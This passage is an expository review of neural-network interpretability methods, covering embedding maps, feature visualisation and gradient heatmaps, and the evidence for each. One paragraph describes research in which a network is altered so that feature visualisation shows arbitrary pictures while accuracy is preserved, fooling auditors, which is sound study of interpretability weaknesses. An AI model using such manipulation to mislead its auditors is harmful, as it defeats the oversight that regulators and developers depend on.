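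A few badly placed inputs can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues added 220 artificial points to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, as encoded by the language model RoBERTa. They designed the points to become near neighbours of many articles, and the silhouette score of the topics on the map fell by half. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause such a drop. Because the artificial points were an attack, the result is only weak evidence of how often ordinary data have this effect. In a separate test, a single such point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but adding several could still change the shape of UMAP's clusters considerably.

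### What repeated runs can reveal

Both programs involve chance, so an analyst may rerun them to try to separate real structure from accident. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) examined how much this helps in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. They ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 data sets, 1,000 times for each set with fewer than 100,000 points and fewer times for larger ones. Rotating or shifting a map doesn't change its meaning, so they aligned each result with the first run before measuring how far the dots had moved.

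The amount of movement differed widely between data sets. On one artificial set of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. Two analysts using the same data and settings could therefore have counted different numbers of clusters.

Another data set was a sample from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters. Its maps barely changed over 1,000 runs, but they all showed the same false patches of higher and lower density, because UMAP was fitting accidental irregularities in the sample that were the same in every run. A second run can therefore give an analyst reason to doubt a cluster, if the cluster moves or disappears, but it can't confirm that the cluster is real.

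A better check is to change the data slightly as well. Nylund and colleagues added random noise or left out some of the points before each run, then took the median position of every dot. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches without much effect on the usual measures of map quality. More noise, or leaving out more points, tended to preserve the overall arrangement but preserve close neighbours less well, and those are the most trustworthy part of a map. The researchers also tried displays that show how far each dot moves, such as ellipses around the dots, but have not tested whether viewers draw better conclusions from them. Their experiments did not include t-SNE, but the Distill article has a small example of the same problem. Points along a knotted loop gave a closed circle in two of five t-SNE runs at a perplexity of 2, and a broken one in the other three. At a perplexity of 50,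 all five maps looked the same.

### How scientists misuse the maps

Warnings about cluster distances have been in print since at least 2016. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined how scientists use dimensionality reduction in practice. These methods, which include t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, replace long lists of numbers with a few coordinates. The team counted 21,249 papers that cited such methods in fields outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business.

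Comparing several clusters was the most common use, in 46 of the 71 papers. Cashman and colleagues found that scientists often interpreted the distances between clusters even where the method does not preserve them. Some papers labelled the axes "TSNE1" and "TSNE2" or added grid lines, as if left and right had meaning, and one divided the plot into quadrants and treated each as a cluster. Many did not report settings such as the perplexity, so readers could not tell whether the scientists had tried several maps and kept the most convenient one.

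Scientists also used maps as informal tests. They measured samples, such as honeys from different flowers, in a new way and took separate clusters on the map as confirmation that the measurements could distinguish the samples. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the full data instead, because it can use information that the map discards.

The review does not count how many papers reached a wrong conclusion, and its sample of 71 is small. PCA was by far the most common method, and several of the criticisms apply only to PCA. One of these is its use for finding clusters, a task better suited to t-SNE and UMAP, according to the review. The review also left out computer science, although one of the physics papers used PCA to map a hidden layer of a neural network. Even so, the review shows that trained researchers publish interpretations of these maps that the methods do not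 support.

These maps can have consequences outside a research field. Nylund and colleagues describe a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The project published a UMAP map with the dots coloured by self-reported race, and the dots appeared to form clearly separate clusters. Critics objected that the figure falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

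### The elephant dispute

Some critics think such maps cannot be fixed. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) objected to their use in a field where each dot is a cell and its list of numbers records the activity of its genes. They trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any shape they chose, such as an elephant or a flower, while keeping the distances between cells as close to the original as it could. On three data sets, the elephant preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They argued that the shapes on the standard maps are therefore arbitrary too.

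Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the comparison used the wrong measures. They concede that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve high-dimensional distances, but find that the standard maps carry useful biological information when measured by whether cells keep their neighbours and whether cells of the same type stay together.

Lause and colleagues are right about what the elephant shows. Two pictures can score equally badly on distances even if one keeps neighbours together and the other scatters them. t-SNE's cost function compares similarities, which are practically zero for all but the nearest points, so it doesn't try to reproduce distances. But their defence only covers viewers who use a map to look for neighbours and groups. Chari and Pachter's criticism holds for viewers who use it to judge distances within and between cell types.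 They chose these distances because scientists often draw conclusions from them, and the review by Cashman and colleagues suggests that scientists do use the maps this way.

The reply also does not guarantee that every map will preserve neighbours. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof that any method for drawing data in a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all possible data sets. Real data are more orderly than most possible data, so maps can still be useful, but the proof is a reason to measure how many neighbours a particular map has kept. A computer can do this by comparing each dot's nearest neighbours on the page with those in the original representations.

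### Whether the maps are faithful to the model

How well a t-SNE map of a neural network supports a claim depends on the claim. If the dots for two photographs are close together, the network may well encode the photographs similarly, and anyone with the activations can check this. The map is poor evidence for claims about distances between clusters, such as the claim that the network separates dogs from vehicles more sharply than dogs from wolves.

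If a developer expects dogs and wolves to form two groups on the map but sees only one, the cause may be the representations or the drawing. To find out which, Van der Hoorn and colleagues examine the links between neighbours before the program draws anything. For each photograph they compute precision, the share of its link weight that goes to photographs with the same label, and recall, which measures how many of the photographs with that label it links to. If a dog's links to other dogs have a total weight of 0.6 and its links to wolves 0.2, its precision is 0.75. No layout can bring out the groups when these values are low across the data, but if they are high and the groups are still missing from the map, the problem is in the layout.

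A t-SNE map that preserves every point's neighbours may still reveal little about what the network has learned. When van der Maaten and Hinton mapped handwritten digits from raw pixel values, without any network, the digits formed almost perfectly separate groups. Ten neat clusters on a map of a digit classifier's representations could therefore come largely from the digits themselves. To show that the network contributed to the separation, a researcher would need to compare the map with a map of the raw images or of the same network's representations before training.

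t-SNE also gives all 4,096 activations equal standing when it computes a distance. AlexNet's last layer does not: it multiplies each activation by a weight, and a small difference in a heavily weighted one can change the label. The map contains no trace of those weights. It can be true to the representations and still leave out how the network uses them to decide.

The first premise therefore holds for some statements about which inputs the network encodes similarly, but not for statements about the size, spacing or number of clusters, which viewers notice first. A viewer cannot tell from the map alone which parts of it to believe.

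## What people have learned about models from embedding maps

A viewer who cannot tell which parts of an embedding map to trust may still get a good idea from it and test that idea another way. The best evidence that these maps are useful comes from cases where researchers saw a pattern, worked out what it might mean, and checked that interpretation against what the model did.

### A map of Space Invaders

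*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. The network receives four recent screens and estimates, for each available action, how many points the program will collect from then on if it takes that action, with later points counting for less. The program normally takes the action with the highest estimate. With the same design and settings for all 49 games, DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them.

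To see how their network encoded a game, Mnih and colleagues let it play Space Invaders for two hours and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output. They made a t-SNE map of these activations, with one dot per game state, and coloured each dot by the points the network predicted. Screens that looked alike tended to land close together. In a few places, screens that looked different but had similar predictions were also close together. They attribute this to the orange bunkers that shelter the player, which matter little near the end of a level.

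Part of the pattern was inevitable. The network calculates its predictions as weighted sums of this layer's activations, so states with almost the same activations must get almost the same prediction. It is more interesting that screens with different pixels had similar activations. The bunkers are a reasonable guess at the cause, and a researcher could test this by erasing them from a late screen and checking whether the prediction changes.

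A second map combined the network's two hours of play with 30 minutes of human play. The two sets of dots overlapped, which Mnih and colleagues take as a sign that the network's representations also work for situations that did not come from its own play. But anyone who plays Space Invaders will see many of the same screens, so a map of the raw screens might have shown a similar overlap. The overlap is therefore weak evidence about what the network learned.

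### Strategies in three games

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) took the idea further in *Graying the black box*. They trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and mapped 120,000 states from each game, using 512 activations per state. Their tool let users colour the map by features of the game, such as the ball's position, click on a dot to see the screen and a heatmap, and step forwards or backwards through the recorded game. A three-dimensional version had arrows from each state to the next.

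In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks on its own. Mnih and colleagues had already reported that the DQN uses this strategy. On the map, Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters of states in which the DQN was digging the tunnel, which differed in the ball's position and direction. Once a game entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished, then moved to clusters in which the ball was above or below the remaining bricks.

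The map helped the researchers divide the program's play into two stages. Their evidence is fairly good because it rests on the order of events in recorded games, which t-SNE cannot distort. They also found a small cluster of states caused by a bug in the game that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network predicted as many points for these states as for states with a finished tunnel, so its representation seemed to reflect what usually happens next as well as what is on the screen.

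Zahavy and colleagues also found a weakness in the program when they coloured the dots on the same map by time. It kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them.

Seaquest shows how a map can mislead someone who looks only at the clusters. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers, and needs six divers to earn a large reward. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. States in which the submarine carried a diver formed their own clusters, but the map's colours showed that the network did not predict more points for these states. From the clusters alone, a developer might have concluded that the network had learned what divers are for. Heatmaps of single screens suggested that it sometimes mistook a diver for an enemy, and the program shot at one diver.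 It never collected more than two.

The clusters correctly showed that the network encoded the presence of a diver, but not what it did with that information. Zahavy and colleagues needed the predictions, heatmaps and recorded play to find that out.

In Pacman, the clusters corresponded to particular patterns of remaining bricks and particular places in the maze. This suggested that the DQN followed a fixed route, and a count of when it collected each of the four bonus bricks confirmed that it did so at very specific times and in a specific order. Other observations led only to suggestions. For example, the states at the start of a game lay in separate areas of the map, and the DQN's predictions for them were wrong. The DQN has no earlier screens at that point and uses blank ones instead, so Zahavy and colleagues proposed using copies of the first screen and testing whether that helps.

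They also tried to rely less on judging the map by eye. A program grouped the states automatically, and none of 10,000 random groupings scored better than the one it chose. Random groupings are easy to beat here, because one of the criteria was how rarely the game moves from one group to another, and a random grouping scatters successive moments of a game over many groups. The program also used the map's coordinates, so any distortion in the map carried over into the groups. A more informative check was to calculate from the recorded rewards and transitions how many points each group should lead to. The results were very close to the network's own predictions, which suggests that the groups preserved much of what matters for the score.

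### The photographer's tag

The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag is probably the most useful case for an auditor, because the model had passed the usual tests. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patterns of light and dark in several regions of a photograph and weights the results. They scored almost the same at recognising horses, with 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

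The researchers first noticed the difference in individual heatmaps. On one photograph, the network's heatmap marked the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's marked the lower left corner, which contained a small source tag. They searched the collection and found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from the same online archive. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

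Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier classified it as a horse. They also compared results for all the horse pictures in the test set with and without a tag. The older classifier recognised considerably more of the horses with a tag, while the network did about equally well on both groups.

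They named this behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The problem persists. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists medical imaging models that respond to hospital identifiers or scanner properties, and language models that pick up on patterns in the prompt.

Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method that sorts them into groups, which they call spectral relevance analysis. It starts with a heatmap for every horse picture and shrinks each one to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The program then links each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. It records the links in a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and writes the number of links of each heatmap on the diagonal of a second table, D. The groups show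 up in the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

Eigenvalues are numbers that a standard calculation in linear algebra derives from such a table. Suppose there are only four heatmaps, and the program links the first to the second and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. If a weak link with a value of 0.1 connects the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is exactly zero now, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so the method counts the eigenvalues before such a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues rescaled L to compare sets of different sizes.

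For the older classifier, the method found four groups of horse pictures. In one, the heatmaps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other things that appear at riding events. The other two groups contained the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The researchers also applied the method to the photographs themselves and to the neural network's heatmaps, and each time found just one densely connected group. The comparison shows that the four groups came from how the older classifier used the photographs, and that sorting the photographs alone would not have revealed the tag. The second Space Invaders map lacks this kind of control.

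The method also revealed a pattern that the researchers had missed when they inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by eye. It found several distinct groups of aeroplane heatmaps, and in one of them the marks were at the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Around aeroplanes, the added strips were usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use them as evidence of an aeroplane. When the researchers filled the strips differently, the network's output changed strongly.

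These results are weaker evidence about embedding maps than they seem. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew t-SNE maps on which the tagged horse pictures formed two well-defined clusters, but the dots stood for heatmaps, not representations. They describe this step as optional and, strictly speaking, not part of the analysis. The map also used the same links as the grouping, so their agreement does not independently confirm the groups. A person still had to look at the pictures in each group to recognise the tag, and only the altered photographs proved that the classifier depended on it.

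An auditor who knows all this understands the older classifier considerably better than before. Unlike someone who saw only coloured dots in separate clusters, she can predict that it may miss a horse without a tag, and she knows how to make it mistake a car for a horse.

### How often anyone checks

Successful examples do not show how often such pictures help. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, the review that warned about poorly tuned t-SNE plots, examined 52 papers about interactive systems for understanding or improving models. Only two papers seemed to acknowledge the limits of such plots, and in both cases the researchers had decided against using them. The 16 papers that used the plots apparently did not discuss their limits.

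Every paper in the review supported its system with a worked example, in which someone used the system and noticed something about a model. Only eight papers (15.4%) measured how well people performed with the system, such as their speed or accuracy on set tasks. Nineteen described or measured what happened to the model after someone acted on an insight. The others, more than 60%, gave no concrete evidence that the system improved anything.

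The review compares a worked example to an existence proof, because it can show that a tool was useful once but not that people do better on average with it than without it. Several teams also asked the same few experts to help design a system and then evaluate it, and many used data sets whose peculiarities were already well known in the field. A team may then keep adjusting its tool until it displays what everyone expected. Researchers also rarely report how long they searched for a good example. Readers ought to know if a researcher tried fifty maps and only one seemed to reveal a flaw.

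A few teams did test what people had noticed. One used PCA to check structures it had found in a network's activations with a different method. Another built DataDebugger, which helps experts correct wrong labels in training data. Its evaluation tracked whether the labels became more accurate. In the review's example, an analyst looks at a scatter plot and sees that pictures labelled "knitwear" and "sweater" are heavily mixed. The model might be unable to tell them apart, people might have labelled them inconsistently, or the plot might have squeezed two groups together. The plot alone can't show which explanation is right, but opening some of the pictures and reading their labels might.

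These 52 papers are only a sample of the field. The review gives no separate figures for the 16 papers with t-SNE-type plots, so those may have been tested more or less thoroughly than the rest.

### From a hypothesis to understanding

People can find hypotheses worth testing by looking at embedding maps. The stages of play in Breakout and the fixed route in Pacman were both noticed this way, and both held up when checked against recorded games. Whether a map also gives people understanding depends on what they can do after seeing it.

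Supporters of visual methods reasonably argue that maps should help. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, point out that pictures appeal to human perception in a way that other explanations do not. Someone can see three clusters on a map at a glance, but not in 120,000 rows of activations. However, they criticise many existing methods for giving "quasi-explanations", their term for any account of a model in terms that have no meaning in the user's own field, such as distances, weights and hidden layers. By this standard, a map that places a patient's brain scan near certain other scans gives a radiologist only a quasi-explanation, unless someone can say what the scans have in common medically.

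They also distinguish a model that is explainable from one that is explained. A model is explainable if an expert can understand it and apply it to new cases. It is explained only if it is also accurate enough and consistent with what she knows about the subject. "A tag in the lower left corner means a horse" is easy to understand and apply, but nobody who knows horses would accept it. The distinction helps in deciding whether to trust a model, but it is the wrong standard for judging a map. A map that helped an auditor discover the tag rule would have improved her understanding of the classifier precisely because the rule is bad.

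Kovalerchuk and colleagues take a definition from Stephen Muggleton and others that is better suited to testing maps. A group of people briefly study a set of rules, then classify new cases without looking at the rules again. Their average accuracy measures how comprehensible the rules are to that group. A related criterion, which dates back to Donald Michie in 1988, requires people who learn the rules to do better than people who study only the training data. Both ideas concern rules written in symbols, but a researcher could apply them to a picture.

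For Breakout, one group could explore the map for ten minutes while another watched recordings of the same games. Both groups would then predict where the program would move the paddle next in new games paused at various moments. If the first group did better, the map would have taught them something that watching the games did not. The checks on the Atari maps described above test whether a claim about the network is true, but they don't measure what people learn from the map. The people who made those claims also knew the games well and had trained the networks themselves.

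Even if the first group did clearly better, the experiment would not show which part of Zahavy and colleagues' tool had helped. The tool combines the map with screenshots, heatmaps and a way to step through the game. Finding out whether the map itself helped would require a third group that used the same tool with the dots in random positions.

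## Pictures of what a single unit responds to

To find out what a single unit responds to, researchers use feature visualisation, in which a program generates an image for that unit. An embedding map covers a whole layer and does not show what its individual units respond to.

### From noise to a picture

The program leaves the trained weights alone and changes the pixels instead. Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values, and a(x) the activation of the chosen unit when the network processes it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states the objective as

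x* = arg max a(x)

where x* is the image with the highest possible activation. There is usually no direct way to calculate it, so the program starts with random noise and repeats a small step many times:

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

The gradient ∂a(x)/∂x has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose. The number η sets the size of the step along the gradient, and the procedure is called gradient ascent. If the researcher picks a channel rather than a single unit, the program usually maximises the average activation over the channel's grid.

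The simplest case is a unit in the first layer. As long as the unit is active, its activation is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, so the gradient is the list of its weights, and every step adds a faint copy of them to the image. If the weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, an edge between light and dark emerges from the noise. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as the image changes. The program reaches a nearby local maximum of the activation, which may not be the highest.

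The edge would gain contrast forever if nothing stopped it. Subtracting a penalty λ‖x‖², which grows with the squared pixel values, makes the steps end at x = w/2λ, a copy of the weights with limited contrast. Deeper units need more than that. As *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) explains, extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns can activate a unit strongly even though they look nothing like a real photograph. *SALVE* (2025) therefore penalises roughness as well:

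x* = arg max [a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)]

TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the two λ's set the strength of the penalties. The program also randomly transforms the image before each step to reduce patterns that activate the unit only in one exact position.

A newer method, MACO, treats the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. It fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and changes only how the waves line up. Other researchers have used a second network that generates realistic images. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that nobody can then tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Penalties cause a milder form of the same problem, because they make the picture smoother whether or not the unit prefers smooth images.

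### Synthetic images or photographs

The alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the few that activate the unit most. These maximally activating examples look natural, but they contain much irrelevant detail. Dog eyes almost always appear in dog faces, so a few photographs of dogs cannot show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. Supporters of feature visualisation say that a synthetic image can show this, because the program adds only what raises the activation.

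In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people can use each kind of picture. They studied GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1, and made the synthetic images with a popular method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, which is a simulation test for one channel instead of the whole model.

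In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. People who knew such networks did no better than laypeople. It also made little difference whether the channels were selected at random or because they seemed easy to interpret.

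Borowski and colleagues defend comparing the two kinds of reference on photographs by arguing that people want to know how a network responds to natural images. This is a good argument, even though the comparison may seem unfair because photographs resemble one kind of reference more than the other. A radiologist, for example, will never need to predict how a network responds to a synthetic image.

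The scores probably overstate what participants understood, because the researchers deliberately made the task easy. One test photograph was among those that activated the unit most strongly, and the other was among those that activated it least. If a unit responds to dog eyes, a participant who thinks it responds to dogs will still choose a photograph of a dog over one of a building.

### Which part of the photograph matters

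The next experiment removed this shortcut. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

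Both copies show the same dog, so knowing that the unit responds to dogs doesn't help. A participant has to know which part of the dog matters and predict what happens when that part disappears. Synthetic images should have their greatest advantage here if they isolate the cause of the activation.

Crowd workers were right 67% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% with no references. Other groups did almost as well as those with synthetic images, scoring between 66% and 67%, when they saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. People without references beat chance because common sense helps. Always choosing the copy whose main object remained visible was right 63% of the time, about four points below the score with synthetic images.

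The crowd workers' scores are unlikely to be due to carelessness, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher. The square patches are crude, though. In some photographs the two positions had similar effects on the unit, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. A test with better-fitting patches might reveal more understanding, but this one does not support the claim that synthetic images show causes better than photographs do.

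### Larger models are not easier to read

A larger network could devote more units to each feature, which might make its units easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested for this effect in nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to a model with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The team used the task with two photographs and collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

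No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. People scored around 80% on every model when the references were photographs. They scored lower with synthetic images, and their scores tended to be lower for more accurate models. Part of that decline may come from the method of generating the images, which researchers had developed mainly on GoogLeNet. The 2023 team adjusted the method's most important settings for each model but could not revisit every choice.

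The same study also shows that high scores are weak evidence that people understand a unit. For two models, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, at about the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and kept the reference images the same. People's scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. Participants had learned something about the few photographs that produce a unit's most extreme activations, but very little about how it responds to the rest.

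Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another weakness in the task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, because they could still rule out the test photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. This shortcut may also have inflated Borowski and colleagues' scores, but it cannot explain all of them, because people in one of their conditions were right about 64% of the time after seeing a single strongly activating synthetic image and no weakly activating ones.

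Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that offer no wrong option to eliminate. Participants either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to appear or described the feature in words. The researchers scored the clicks on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Participants scored 86 on features from a model trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 on features from four more recent general-purpose models. They felt most confident about features from DINOv2, for which their clicks were least accurate.

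Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the scores do not show what the synthetic image contributed. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's performance is unrelated to how interpretable it is, but six models are too few to establish this. One of the correlations was −0.77 and still not statistically significant.

### A picture from outside the normal range

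A synthetic image may be a poor guide because the network processes it differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can exploit this difference. They altered a network so that feature visualisation produced whatever they wanted, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell by less than half a percentage point. An auditor relying on the pictures would have learned nothing true about the altered units. A company that wanted to hide something from a regulator would have a motive to do this, although the researchers do not know whether the threat is realistic.

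They also examined GoogLeNet without tampering with it. If a synthetic picture for the label "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same inner units as photographs of cats. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for synthetic pictures resembled those for matching photographs no more than the activations for unrelated photographs did. The similarity rose only towards the end. The mismatch extended to layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. It would be harmless if it were confined to the earliest layers, since a drawing of a cat also has different textures from a photograph.

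The paper's third argument is mathematical. Feature visualisation looks for the input that activates a unit most, and sometimes also the one that activates it least. Suppose two units reach their highest activation, 1, on the same image and their lowest, 0, on another, but on nearly all photographs one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their pictures are identical, so no one can use them to tell the units apart. Someone who always guesses 0.5 is never off by more than half the range, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that the pictures cannot guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general.

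This result concerns what can be guaranteed for arbitrary functions, which trained networks are not, and people in the experiments did predict activations better than chance. But the result is consistent with the finding that predictions get much worse just below the top of a unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring a network, but advise against using it to confirm what a unit does.

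VITAL is meant to make the pictures look more like real photographs. The program collects photographs, or fragments of them, that strongly activate the unit and records the activations they cause in earlier layers. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution, instead of maximising one activation. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and pairs the values in order. For example, the lists 1, 7, 3 and 2, 9, 2 become 1, 3, 7 and 2, 2, 9, and the mean squared difference is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. An image full of repeated dog eyes would have too many high values, so the difference would be large. For inner units, the program also gives less weight to activations that do not affect the chosen unit, such as those caused by grass behind a bird.

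VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise. A separate image model, CLIP, identified the intended label for 67% of the pictures VITAL made for one network's labels, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. In a study, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of other methods, and their descriptions of them came closer to the right label. Most of this evidence concerns how plausible the pictures look, and a picture can look more like a dog without helping anyone predict which photographs will activate a unit. If the unit responds only to a dog's eyes, a picture that imitates photographs more closely is also more likely to include the rest of the face.

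### Units with several meanings

All these pictures are easiest to use if each unit stands for one thing. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) mentions recordings of human brain cells that behaved somewhat like this, firing selectively for a particular person, such as Jennifer Aniston. But many units in neural networks respond to more than one kind of thing, and researchers call these units polysemantic. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. Another, in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), responds to polka dots and metal textures.

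The usual explanation for units with several meanings is that a network has more features to encode than it has units, so it encodes features as combinations of units. Suppose a layer has two units. Donuts activate only the first, dogs only the second, and carrots both. Later layers can then distinguish three things with two units, as long as donuts and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph. Researchers call this superposition. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), the random weights at the start of training can also produce units with several meanings.

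One picture of the first unit would mislead, because gradient ascent climbs to a single peak. The program might draw donuts, and a viewer would then wrongly predict that the unit ignores carrots. Several pictures from different starting points, or a larger set of photographs, may reveal that it responds to both. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits a unit's example images into two groups and measures how far their meanings diverge. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) instead keeps only a subset of examples that resemble one another. This makes the unit easier to name, but the name will be incomplete if the subset includes the donuts and leaves out the carrots.

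People can also disagree about whether a unit has one meaning or two. A unit that responds to aeroplanes and airports has two meanings, or one if "aviation" counts as a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a network may use concepts that people have no natural way to describe. Images that look unrelated may therefore share a concept that the network uses.

Many researchers now look for features in combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Colin and colleagues used this method in their experiments and obtained 7,680 features for most of the models, with 38 active for any one patch of an image. Researchers can make synthetic images and collect photographs for these features as they do for units.

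### From a unit to a decision

Even a feature with one clear meaning may have no effect on the model's output, and a coherent set of example images may not establish that it has one, according to *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A researcher has to change the feature's activation and see whether the output changes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also calls for controlled experiments of this kind.

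Pictures of what a unit responds to don't show how much it affects the model's output. Suppose one unit in AlexNet's second-to-last layer responds to fur and another to floppy ears. For one photograph, the fur unit has an activation of 5 and the ear unit 2. To calculate the score for "beagle", the last layer multiplies these activations by weights of 0.1 and 1.5, so fur adds 0.5 and ears add 3. The ear unit adds six times as much to the score, even though the fur unit responded more strongly. For another label, the weight on fur could be negative, and the same activation would then lower that label's score.

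Like an embedding map, the pictures of the two units don't show these weights, so a person could know exactly what both units respond to and still not know why the network answered "beagle" rather than "basset hound". Some researchers add the weights by linking pictures of units into diagrams of the computation.

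## How heatmaps of a decision are computed and whether they reflect the model

A heatmap marks how much each part of a photograph contributed to one label's score, so it takes account of the weights that pictures of single units leave out. Researchers have defined this contribution in several ways, which can give different heatmaps for the same decision.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let S(x) be the network's score for a label, before softmax, when it processes photograph x. The simplest heatmap is the gradient of this score:

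E(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

A gradient heatmap shows how quickly the model's score changes with each pixel value. The program usually sets a pixel's brightness on the map to the largest absolute gradient among its three colours. Feature visualisation uses the same kind of gradient to change the pixels, while this method leaves the photograph unchanged.

How fast a score changes with a feature can differ greatly from how much the feature contributes to the score. Suppose the score for "beagle" rises from 0 to 1 as the strength of an ear pattern rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. In a photograph where the strength is 2, the gradient is zero, so the ears stay dark on the map even though the score would be 0 without them.

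Integrated gradients avoid this problem by starting from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, and fading in the photograph:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline to the photograph. For each pixel, the program averages the gradient over this path and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In the ear example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives 1, the whole rise in the score. In general, the values for all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness.

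The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the photograph matches it, so the pixel's value on the map is zero whatever the network does with it. The black eye of a woodpecker could determine the label and still be missing from the map.

### Grad-CAM and the evidence it drops

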